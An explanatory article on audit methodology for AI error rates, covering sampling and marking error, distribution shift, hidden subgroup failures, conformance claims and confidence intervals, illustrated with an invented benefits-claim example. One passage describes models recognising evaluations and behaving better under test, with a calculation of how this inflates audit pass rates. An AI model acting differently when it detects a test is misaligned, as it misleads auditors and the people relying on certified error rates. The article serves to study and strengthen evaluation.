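# Estimating an AI system's error rate before deployment: what audits can establish when populations shift and subgroups differ

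## What an audited error rate is and why the rate in use can differ

An AI system's error rate is the share of cases on which it gives a wrong or unacceptable result. An audit is a systematic test of the system by a party independent of its developer, made to support a decision about its use, such as whether a hospital should buy it or a ministry should deploy it. The auditor runs the system on a set of cases, called the test set. A grader, which may be a person, a rule or another AI model, decides which results were errors, and the auditor reports the share of results that were errors.

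An audit that reports "2% errors" gives the system's error rate on the cases the auditor tested, under the conditions of the test. People usually read that figure as a forecast of the error rate in use. The forecast can be good, but it can also be badly wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, because the system will be used on other cases and under other conditions. The cases, people and conditions involved in real use make up the system's deployment population.

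### An average over a stated population

In an invented example, a benefits agency is considering software, built on a language model, that reads each claim file and marks it eligible or ineligible. The agency will use the software only if it errs on fewer than 5% of claims. An auditor runs it on 400 of last year's claims, and experienced officers check every result. They find 8 errors, an audited error rate of 2%. Real agencies are moving in this direction. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI tools that flag potential problems in food-benefit cases.

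That 2% is an average over different kinds of claim. If kind 1 makes up a share q₁ of all claims and the system errs on it with probability p₁, and so on for the other kinds, then

error rate = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

Suppose 350 of the 400 claims came from people in ordinary employment, with 3 errors among them (0.9%), and 50 came from self-employed people, with 5 errors (10%). Weighting each rate by its group's share of the claims gives the overall 2%. The error rates (the p's) depend on the software, but the shares (the q's) depend on who applies for benefits. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) bases a scheme for regulating AI on this formula. Under the scheme, a company must declare the mix of contexts along with the failure rate, because the rate can't be interpreted without it.

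Evaluators often don't state which population an error rate covers. *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. A single score can blur the two. A rate that covers only the 400 old claims is no use to the benefits agency, because its officers have already decided those claims and it needs to know the rate for next year's.

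The overall rate also mixes two kinds of mistake. Suppose 40 of the 400 claims were ineligible and the software passed 6 of them. Its false negative rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. If it also wrongly marked 2 of the 360 eligible claims as ineligible, its false positive rate is 2 out of 360, or about 0.6%. Neither rate can be calculated from the overall rate alone. If only 12 of the 400 claims had been ineligible, software that passed every claim would have had an error rate of 3% and met the agency's limit.

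For this reason testers often measure the two on separate sets of cases. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the National Physical Laboratory's independent test of the face-search software used in Britain's Police National Database. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in a reference database and 3,914 for people who were not. With a strict threshold for declaring a match, the software produced no false positives and found the right person in 91.9% of the searches for people in the database.

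### Five parts of the gap

In this hypothetical example, we change the conditions of the agency's audit to match real use, one feature at a time, and measure the error rate after each change. The figures are invented, and in a real audit nobody would know most of them.

| Change | Error rate | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None: 400 old claims, 8 marked as errors | 2.0% | |
| Unlimited claims from the same files | 2.3% | Sampling error, 0.3 points |
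| A grader who never makes mistakes | 3.0% | Marking error, 0.7 points |
| The claims the agency will really receive | 4.1% | Different population, 1.1 points |
| The software version and office routines of real use | 4.6% | Different system or setting, 0.5 points |
| No sign to the software that anyone is testing it | 5.2% | Changed behaviour under test, 0.6 points |

Some parts of the gap can raise the error rate while others lower it, and by luck they may cancel out. The size of each part can also depend on the order of the changes, so the table is more useful for thinking about the gap than for measuring it.

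**Sampling error** is the part due to chance alone. Its typical size is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate and n the number of cases. For a rate of 2%, that is 0.7 percentage points with 400 claims and 0.07 points with 40,000. A standard confidence interval, the range often reported with an audited rate, reflects only sampling error. Chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between the agency's audited rate and the true rate for such claims. If the software truly erred on 5% of them, only about one audit in 600 would find 8 or fewer errors.

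A bigger test does not help with the other four parts. With 40,000 claims from the same files, the auditor in the table would report a rate very close to 2.3%, with a narrow interval around it, and the rate in use would still be 5.2%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limit in its own method for AI agents that revise themselves, where fresh audit data account for sampling uncertainty but do not correct an invalid standard of judgement or a sample from the wrong population.

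**Marking error** arises when the grader passes wrong results or fails right ones. It can be large where "wrong" is a matter of judgement. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, had three AI models judge the same 120 conversations for deception by a chatbot, using the same written criteria. One judge found 80% of the conversations acceptable and another 95%, equivalent to error rates of 20% and 5%. Two of the judges had overall rates within two percentage points of each other but disagreed about 26 of the conversations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI "scribes", which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They found that between 28% and 97% of the same sampled notes failed, depending on the standard of review.

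Adding test items can, in a sense, make this worse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows by simulation that the variation due to the choice of judge and prompt does not shrink as the number of test items grows. The usual confidence interval does shrink, so it contains the true value less and less often.

The third part, a **different population**, arises when the test cases do not match the cases in use. Its several forms call for different remedies.

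A **different system or setting** can make the error rate in use differ from the audited rate even if the claims match perfectly. deVadoss treats an audit result as valid only for a frozen configuration of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. If the developer updates the model a week after the audit, the 2% was measured on software that the agency no longer runs. How people use the software matters too. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) lists human error, misuse and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) among the reasons why medical AI does worse in hospitals than in tests. An agency that relies on its officers to catch the software's mistakes should expect them to catch fewer on a busy day than when an auditor is watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluators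 to document the system version, the environment and the assumptions that connect test behaviour to real risk.

**Changed behaviour under test** became a practical worry more recently than the other four. Some language models can tell that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may act differently as a result. deVadoss calculated what this could do to an audit with the agency's 5% limit and 400 cases, where a system passes with at most 11 failures. A system that truly fails on 6% of cases would pass with probability 0.002. If it recognised every test case and failed 60% less often as a result, it would pass with probability 0.743. deVadoss assumed these inputs and tested no real model. The evidence from real models is milder so far. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which leading models handled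 the same tasks differently depending on who they believed was asking, though the effects were small on average. A simple classifier cannot notice a test, so this part of the gap is zero for it.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between testing and use in the mix of cases or in how cases relate to correct answers.

In a **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for a given input does not. Suppose gig work spreads and half of next year's claims come from self-employed people, up from one in eight in the test set. If the software still gets 10% of their claims and 0.9% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate rises from 2% to 5.4%, past the limit, even though it handles each claim as well as before. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a similar example, in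 which hard cases become more common but no case becomes harder to predict.

A **prevalence shift** changes how common each true outcome is, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose a familiar type of false claim becomes more common and the ineligible share doubles from 10% to 20%. The software still misses 15% of ineligible claims and wrongly marks 0.6% of eligible ones, so its overall error rate rises to 3.4%. It would cross 5% once about 31% of claims were ineligible. Prevalence can differ even between parts of one public dataset. In CLINC, a collection of requests to a chat assistant, 18.18% of the official test mix falls outside the assistant's scope, compared with 6.25% of the evaluation pool that *Available Guardrails* (2026) used.

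The condition that cases with a given outcome look the same in both populations is a strong one. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines a medical risk model moved to patients among whom the predicted event is rarer. It uses "prevalence shift" to mean only the observed difference in how common the event is, and makes no assumption about how the patients look. New fraudsters may also write their claims differently from the old ones.

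In a **conditional shift**, the same input has a different correct answer, or a different chance of each outcome. Suppose Parliament lowers the savings limit for claimants, and 4% of claims come from people whose savings lie between the new limit and the old. Their files look just as they would have last year, but they are no longer eligible. Software that still applies the old rule gets nearly all of these claims wrong, and its error rate rises to almost 6%. This kind of shift is the hardest to deal with because the incoming claims look normal. *Available Guardrails* notes that when the inputs keep their old distribution, comparing old inputs with new ones gives no information for making a correction. Someone therefore has to obtain new correct answers.

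These changes rarely occur separately. In a single month, a recession could bring more self-employed claimants, more ineligible claims and an emergency rule change.

### What an average hides

Even with no shift, the overall error rate of 2% understates the rate for self-employed claimants, which is 10%. The overall rate can be this much lower because self-employed people filed only an eighth of the claims. The smaller a subgroup is, the higher its error rate can be before the overall rate reflects it. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases has a failure rate of 15% and everyone else has a rate of 2%, so the overall rate is 2.13%. The system would pass an audit of 400 cases against a 5% limit about 85% of the time, and the audit would include, on average, four members of the subgroup.

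The face-search test gives a real example of this, and shows that breaking the average down once may not be enough. At a looser match threshold than the one described above, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The 5.5% figure averages very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%). Liu and colleagues call the same problem in medicine "hidden stratification", where performance drops in some subset of patients but the aggregate figures do not reveal it.

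### Independence, access and purpose

An auditor's independence depends above all on having no stake in the result. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a more apt word than "audit" when a product team tests its own product. Independence is a matter of degree, though. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) concerns another face-search program, which the National Physical Laboratory tested after the British government had already chosen it for a new national police service. The laboratory was independent of the program's developer, but its client was the buyer. Personal closeness can also compromise an auditor, as money can. Two experts whom Krywko interviewed feared that outside evaluators with desks inside an AI company would come to identify with its staff.

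Audits also differ in what the auditor can access. An auditor who sees only the system's outputs ("black-box" access) can submit cases and count errors, which is enough to compute an error rate. Liu and colleagues think this provides most of the benefit of fuller access. Internal data, such as the model's parameters, code and training material, help an auditor work out why errors happen and where to look for more. Records from live use help an auditor compare the test with actual use because they show whom the system serves and under what conditions, but they often lack a reliable correct answer for each case.

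An audit that estimates an error rate needs cases that represent the deployment population, typically a random sample, while an audit meant to find failures needs the cases most likely to break the system. If the agency's auditor wrote 200 claims designed to trick the software and it failed on 60 of them, that 30% would not show whether the software met the 5% limit, though the 60 failures might be well worth fixing. But a random sample of 400 claims could easily miss a rare but dangerous fault. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a US government programme that separates these purposes, with one kind of test for whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming for malicious use, and field tests with human users.

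Readers cannot always tell from a published percentage which kind of audit produced it. Fogliato and colleagues designed 120 test conversations to provoke deception and divided them equally among 24 combinations of deceptive behaviour and circumstance, so their rates describe that design and not a chatbot's ordinary traffic. Fox and colleagues ran twelve separate searches through 565 notes and found 13,678 possible errors. After filtering and an adversarial review, 618 remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them. They could report that share as a rate for their collection because they had searched every note in it, not only the suspicious ones. An auditor who picks each new case based on earlier failures will find more failures for the same effort, but the raw share of failures among those cases does not estimate the rate in use.

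## Stating the claim: which system, which errors, which population

Before choosing any test cases, the auditor should write down the statement that the audit will test. "The software errs on fewer than 5% of claims" is too vague. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether it is true, because they have different versions of the software in mind or because only one of them counts an unanswered claim as an error.

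deVadoss proposes a standard form for such statements, the conformance claim. Its main parts are a frozen configuration of the system, a declared mix of cases, a failure limit, a confidence level, a time horizon and a fallback. Put together, they state that this configuration, on this mix of cases, fails less often than the limit. An auditor certifies the claim with a fresh audit. The deployer (the organisation using the system) then relies on it until the horizon passes, the configuration changes or monitoring raises an alarm, and after that switches to the fallback.

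The limit means little without the confidence level. In deVadoss's examples the level is 2.5%, so a system whose true error rate is at or above the limit passes at most 2.5% of the time. With 400 cases, this sets the pass mark at 11 errors. A level of 10% would allow 14. Software that made 13 errors would therefore fail at the 2.5% level but pass at 10%, so the agency and the auditor should settle the level before anyone sees the results.

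The horizon limits how long the claim holds, so an agency cannot cite a 2026 audit in 2030. deVadoss measures the horizon in cases handled and compares the expiring claim to an American airworthiness certificate, which stays in force only while the aircraft's maintenance follows the rules.

A claim about the software's error rate should specify the fallback, because switching the software off makes more work for officers. Suppose the software deteriorates until it errs on 8% of claims, while officers working by hand err on 1%. Going back to the officers prevents seven errors per hundred claims, which is worthwhile only if avoiding those errors justifies the extra work. A regulator who counted only errors would favour switching the software off however much extra work that required.

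### Which system

The agency would be buying a frozen configuration that includes the language model, written instructions to the model (the prompt), a tool that reads scanned documents, and settings such as how long the model may reason. If any of these changes, the claim no longer applies.

Even a one-sentence change to a prompt can affect a system's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, when the company added an instruction telling its coding assistant to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After release, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it. Users had also complained about two earlier changes, a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug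 that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning.

Larger changes to the surrounding software can have larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same but its "harness" changed. The harness is the code that feeds the model information, runs its tools and checks its output. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming problems with one harness and 55.4% with another. In another case, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The paper's argument is about long tasks with many steps, so it may not apply to reading a single claim file.

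The company that hosts a model can affect its test scores. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB2*, tested the same model weights on office work through two hosting services and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25. The first service accepted at most four images per request, and some tasks needed thirteen. They ran the test only once on each service, so chance may account for part of the difference, but a benefits agency with long scanned files could easily run into the same kind of limit.

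*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) suggests that such effects do not occur everywhere. In 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on safety tests, two of three common harnesses changed the pooled score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task into pieces for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Yet on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the same harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So a strict rule about configurations will force some repeat audits that find no change, and nobody can reliably predict which ones. The agency can at least ask the developer to release its updates in batches.

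### Which errors

deVadoss takes the definition of a failure as given, so the auditor has to add it to the claim. The choice can decide the result of the audit.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so an auditor who defined an error as a wrong cost prediction would have found little racial bias.

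The results for health were very different. At the score above which the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Costs were a poor measure of need because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), like some other accounts, attributes this rise to giving the algorithm a better target. Obermeyer's team tested that separately,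 by training new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled their share, which is a large increase but smaller than the one in the simulation.

*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for replacing a hard question with one that is easier to compute. An auditor may be able to detect this with fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method for comparing possible targets to the health-cost example and identified the least biased target using a sample of 1,024 patients.

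The benefits agency could make the same substitution. Last year's decisions are already on file, so the easiest definition of an error is any result that differs from the old decision. But suppose officers wrongly refused 12 of the 400 claims because the paperwork was untidy, and the software refuses the same 12. Under that definition, all 12 refusals count as correct. If an error is instead any result that differs from what the law entitles the person to, the 12 refusals add three percentage points to the error rate.

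The definition must also specify how much evidence the grader needs before marking an error. When Fogliato and colleagues told an AI judge to flag deception on any plausible evidence, it accepted about 80% of a chatbot's conversations, compared with more than 90% of the same conversations when they told it to flag only clear and direct evidence.

The system may also give no usable answer in some cases. Suppose the software makes 8 errors and returns "cannot decide" on 20 other claims. If the auditor leaves those 20 out, the error rate is 8 out of 380, or 2.1%. If the auditor counts them as errors, it is 28 out of 400, or 7%, and the software fails. Stenstrom and colleagues found that leaving out failed responses changed the ranking of the systems they tested. Either rule can be reasonable, since an officer can handle the undecided claims, but the agency has to choose one before the audit.

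### Who declares the population

The party that knows most about the future cases is often the one that wants the system to pass. In deVadoss's scheme, the deployer declares the mix of future cases. European law gives the developer a similar role. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. A 2026 amending regulation on EUR-Lex repeats, in a passage on safety components, that the provider determines the purpose. The Act applies only in part so far and takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated.

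A narrow declaration can be honest. A developer may state that its software is only for claims from employees, and if the agency uses it only for those, nothing is wrong. The declaration becomes a problem when it describes easy cases and the agency then uses the software on hard ones.

If the agency declares that 12.5% of claims will come from self-employed people and the true share is 50%, the audit will measure an error rate of 2% on average, but the rate in use will be 5.4%, as in the earlier example of covariate shift. The 3.4-point difference is the share of claims put in the wrong group (37.5%) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' error rates (9.1 points). With more than two kinds of case, multiplying the share put in the wrong group by the gap between the highest and lowest error rates gives the largest understatement that a false declaration can cause.

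deVadoss simulated how a deployer might exploit this. The study had 500 invented worlds, each with eight kinds of case, a random true mix, and a failure rate between 1% and 12% for each kind. The deployer could tilt the declaration as far as it liked towards the kinds with failure rates of 5% or less, and the auditor then drew 400 cases from the declared mix. With honest declarations the average chance of certification was 0.023. With the most favourable ones it was 0.48. In the 421 worlds where the system's true failure rate was above the limit, the chance of certification went from 0.002 to 0.457.

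The study did not test a real AI system or observe a real deployer. It also assumed that the deployer knows the true mix of cases and the failure rate for each kind, which few would. The figures show how much a deployer could gain from a false declaration under those assumptions, but they are not evidence of how often anyone makes one.

### Charging for a false declaration

deVadoss's remedy is to compare the declared mix with the realised mix, meaning the cases that actually arrive, and to charge the deployer for the mismatch. Each arriving case gets a score:

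score = Σⱼ (declared share of kind j − xⱼ)²

Here xⱼ is 1 if the case is of kind j and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that the agency declares that 12.5% of claims will be self-employed, and half turn out to be. Each self-employed claim scores 0.875² + 0.875² = 1.53 and each other claim scores 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.03, for an average of 0.78. If the agency had declared 50%, every claim would have scored 0.5, and no other declaration gives an average as low. This scoring rule is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

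The deployer pays the average score multiplied by a penalty weight that the regulator chooses. The table gives the simulated results when certification is worth 1 to the deployer.

| Penalty weight | Share of the mix put in the wrong place | Chance of certification | Chance of certification when the true rate is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0.482 | 0.457 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.384 | 0.342 |
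| 2 | 15% | 0.216 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.039 | 0.002 |

However heavy the penalty, it never makes every deployer completely honest, because it grows with the square of the misstatement. Misstating the self-employed share by 1 point adds 0.0002 to the expected score, while misstating it by 10 points adds 0.02, a hundred times as much. For small misstatements, the gain in the chance of passing grows only in proportion to the misstatement. So wherever misstating the mix would help a deployer at all, a small enough misstatement helps more than the penalty hurts.

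What the regulator gets is a limit on how much failure the deployer can profitably hide. deVadoss proves that this is at most

½ × (gap between the worst and best kinds) × √(number of kinds × value of certification ÷ penalty weight)

For eight kinds, a gap of 11 points and a weight of 10, the proof limits what a deployer could hide to 4.9 points, which is nearly useless when the failure limit is 5%. The simulated deployers put only 0.9% of the mix in the wrong place on average, which could hide about a tenth of a point. A regulator who used a weight of 10 would therefore be relying more on the simulation than on the proof.

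The scheme also needs someone other than the deployer to see the real cases and sort them into kinds. deVadoss suggests cloud platforms and app stores, whose logs may contain this information. A deployer whose honest forecast was made wrong by a recession would pay the same charge as one who lied. The score also doesn't detect changes within a kind. If "self-employed" covers both accountants with tidy books and couriers with none, the share of self-employed claims could match the declaration while the claims became much harder.

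### The claim for the benefits software

The agency forecasts from recent applications that a quarter of next year's claims will come from self-employed people. It gives the auditor the records it used, so the auditor can check the forecast. Their completed claim about the system's error rate, with invented details, is as follows.

| Part | What the agency and the auditor agree |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 4.2 of the software, with its model, prompt, document reader, hosting service and settings all frozen |
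| Permitted use | Marking new claims as eligible or ineligible, but not deciding appeals |
| Declared mix | 75% of claims from people in ordinary employment, 25% from self-employed people |
| Error | Any result that differs from the person's entitlement under the current rules, or no result at all |
| Failure limit | Fewer than 5% of claims |
| Confidence level | At most a 2.5% chance of passing if the true rate is 5% or more, which allows 11 errors in 400 fresh claims |
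| Horizon | The next 50,000 claims, or until Parliament changes the rules |
| Monitoring | Officers recheck a random sample, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole horizon |
| Fallback | Officers decide every claim by hand |

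## Sampling cases, marking them and computing the interval

The auditor now needs 400 benefit claims to test the software on. The simplest sound method is to list every file in the declared population, number them and let a random number generator pick 400. Picking "typical" files by hand would be unsound. Replacing a file because its scans are hard to read would be unsound too, since the software may go wrong on exactly those files.

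Suppose the auditor draws the sample properly, the officers mark every result correctly, and each claim comes from a different person, so that an error on one claim doesn't make an error on another more likely. If the software makes 8 errors, or 2%, any difference between that 2% and the true rate is due to chance, and the auditor can calculate how large the difference might be.

### The exact interval

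If the true error rate is p, the chance of exactly k errors in 400 claims is

C(400, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of 400. Adding up these chances for every k from 0 to 8 gives the chance of a result at least as good as the one the auditor got.

| True error rate | Chance of 8 or fewer errors in 400 claims |
|---|---|
| 2% | 59% |
| 3% | 15% |
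| 4% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.17% |

The upper end of the interval is 3.9%, the true error rate at which the chance of 8 or fewer errors falls to 2.5%. The lower end is 0.9%, the true rate at which the chance of 8 or more errors is 2.5%. This range is the exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. Statistical software computes the upper end as the 97.5th percentile of the beta distribution Beta(9, 392) and the lower end as the 2.5th percentile of Beta(8, 393).

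The "95%" means that if auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this software's true error rate is in this particular range.

### What 400 claims can settle

The agency cares mostly about the upper end of the interval, which serves as a one-sided 97.5% upper confidence bound. In repeated audits, the true rate would exceed this bound at most 2.5% of the time. The bound is 4.9% with 11 errors and 5.2% with 12, so the pass mark is 11.

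This protects the agency well against bad software but makes it hard for good software to pass. The table shows how often software with a given true error rate would pass, and roughly how many claims the auditor would need to sample to give it an 80% chance of passing.

| True error rate | Chance of passing with 400 claims | Claims needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 350 |
| 3% | 46% | 850 |
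| 4% | 12% | 3,500 |
| 5% | 1.9% | None: it should fail |

Software that errs on 4% of claims complies with the limit, yet it passes only about one time in eight. A failed audit therefore shows only that 400 claims were not enough to rule out a breach. Testing 3,500 claims would help, but at 20 minutes per claim, an officer would need nearly 1,200 hours instead of 133. The agency should consider these numbers before it fixes the sample size, because afterwards there will be pressure to test a few more claims. The pass mark is valid only if the auditor chose the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks the results continuously needs a different kind of interval.

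### Why the familiar formula fails

Many evaluators use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)

For 8 errors in 400 this gives 0.6% to 3.4%, so the upper end is half a percentage point too low. If the auditor used the formula to check the software against the agency's limit, the software could make 13 errors and still pass. Software with a true error rate of exactly 5% would then pass 6.1% of the time, more than twice the chance the agency agreed to.

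The formula has two faults at low error rates. It puts the same margin on both sides, although the true rate has much more room to be above 2% than below it. It also takes the margin from the observed rate, so an audit that finds few errors by luck gets a narrow interval as well. An audit that finds none gets an interval of zero width, as if the software were certain never to fail. (The exact upper bound for no errors in 400 is 0.9%.)

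In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 80,000 small test sets, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the familiar 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. That average includes many rates near the middle of the range, where the interval works best. For a true error rate of 2% and 100 cases, the binomial formula above shows that the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of such audits find no errors.

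Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects the bell-curve method, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. They prefer both to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also favours Wilson for a single pass/fail rate with 15 to 100 cases. He warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases from the test set. If the test set contains no errors, neither does any redraw.

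The choice of method hardly matters for the agency. The Wilson interval also ends at 3.9%, and all three methods allow 11 errors. In a closer case, a regulator has a reason to accept the extra width of the exact interval, because its guarantee holds whatever the true error rate is, while the guarantees of the other two are only approximate.

### Claims that come in clusters

Now suppose the 400 claims came from only 40 people, with ten claims each. If the software misreads one person's handwritten payslips, it will probably misread them on all ten claims. Statisticians measure this with the within-claimant correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an error on one claim tells the auditor nothing about the same person's other claims, and 1 if the software always gets a person's claims all right or all wrong. With m claims from each person, the sample carries the information of

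n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent claims. If ρ is 0.2, that is 400 ÷ 2.8, or about 143. With 8 errors the interval now runs from roughly 0.4% to 6%, and the software fails. With 143 independent claims it could make only 2 errors, a rate of 1.4%, and still pass.

More claims from the same people would help very little. Doubling the sample to 800 would raise the effective number from 143 to 167, and it could not exceed 200 (40 ÷ 0.2) however many claims were added. Drawing one claim per person avoids this problem.

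*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a language-model test score can be much less precise when the problems come from few sources. In one set of school maths problems, each template produces many variants. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from draw to draw. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

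The correlation was about 0.74 on those maths problems but typically only 0.034 between programming tasks from the same code repository, so an auditor can't use a value of ρ estimated on another kind of test. Even with the lower correlation, forty programming tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

An auditor also can't easily estimate ρ from a sample with few clusters. One standard method resamples whole clusters, and with 10 templates its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With a single repository they never did, because there was only one cluster to resample. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ beforehand on separate questions and widening the ordinary interval to match, which restored coverage on the clustered maths tests to between 93% and 98%. The benefits auditor could do the same with a pilot on other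 claimants.

A high ρ does not prove that the claimants themselves are the cause, because some of the correlation within claimants could come from differences between types of claim. An auditor can control these differences by fixing the mix of claim types. Qiu shows a similar effect on a different maths test, where the formula correctly predicted extra variation when problems were grouped by subject and difficulty. The extra variation vanished once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

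### Running the same claim twice

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the software might mark a claim eligible on Monday and ineligible on Tuesday. Running each claim several times shows how consistent the software is, and the runs of each claim form their own cluster.

How much the repeats help depends on whether the auditor wants the accuracy on the fixed questions or on all similar ones. The NIST guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. With enough repeats, an evaluator can learn benchmark accuracy almost perfectly. Generalised accuracy, which the agency needs, stays uncertain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

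Suppose half of the variation in the software's results comes from differences between claims and half from its inconsistency on the same claim. Running all 400 claims five times would reduce the typical sampling error from 0.70 points to 0.54. No number of repeats would get it below about 0.5, which the auditor could reach by testing 400 more claims once each. But a big advantage of repeats is that an officer has to work out the correct answer only once per claim.

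Keller and colleagues compared ways of computing the intervals using 22 language models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The ordinary formula, applied to the average score, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, its intervals were valid but less precise than those from methods that used repeated runs. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed GPQA questions but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer could not conclude that the higher scorer would do better on new questions.

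Generalised linear mixed models gave the narrowest valid intervals for generalised accuracy. In these models, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are assumed to follow a particular distribution. The intervals are narrow partly because of that assumption. An evaluator with 22 language models' answers to every question can partly check it, but the benefits auditor has one system and 8 errors, and would mostly have to accept it unchecked.

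Mixed models can also separate inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question from differences in difficulty between questions. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. The models were less consistent on repeated questions in the logical fallacies task, while their scores varied more from question to question in the task of word problems about tables. An evaluator would gain more from repeating questions in the first task and from adding new questions in the second.

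NIST also drafted practical guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton objected that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. The agency needs repeated runs for the same reason. An audit with one run per claim would give the same error rate for software that always fails on the same 2% of claims as for software that fails on a different 2% each time, but only the first gives officers a pattern they can look for.

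### Very small samples

Some audits can't afford anything close to 400 cases. A single task in some tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars in model usage, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is meant to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

The method is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution of the error rates that seem plausible before the test. The evaluator then updates the prior with the test data to get a posterior distribution, and the range that holds 95% of the posterior is the 95% credible interval. The method is also hierarchical. It models runs within questions and questions within subject areas, so estimates for groups with little data also draw on data from the other groups.

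With very few cases, the prior can affect the interval more than the test does. Suppose the auditor can test only 15 claims and finds 1 error. The exact interval runs from 0.2% to 32%, which is too wide to be useful to the agency. If the auditor uses a prior worth 100 earlier claims with 2 errors, the interval shrinks to between about 0.5% and 6%. Most of that improvement comes from the earlier claims, so the narrower interval is reliable only if the new software resembles whatever produced the earlier results.

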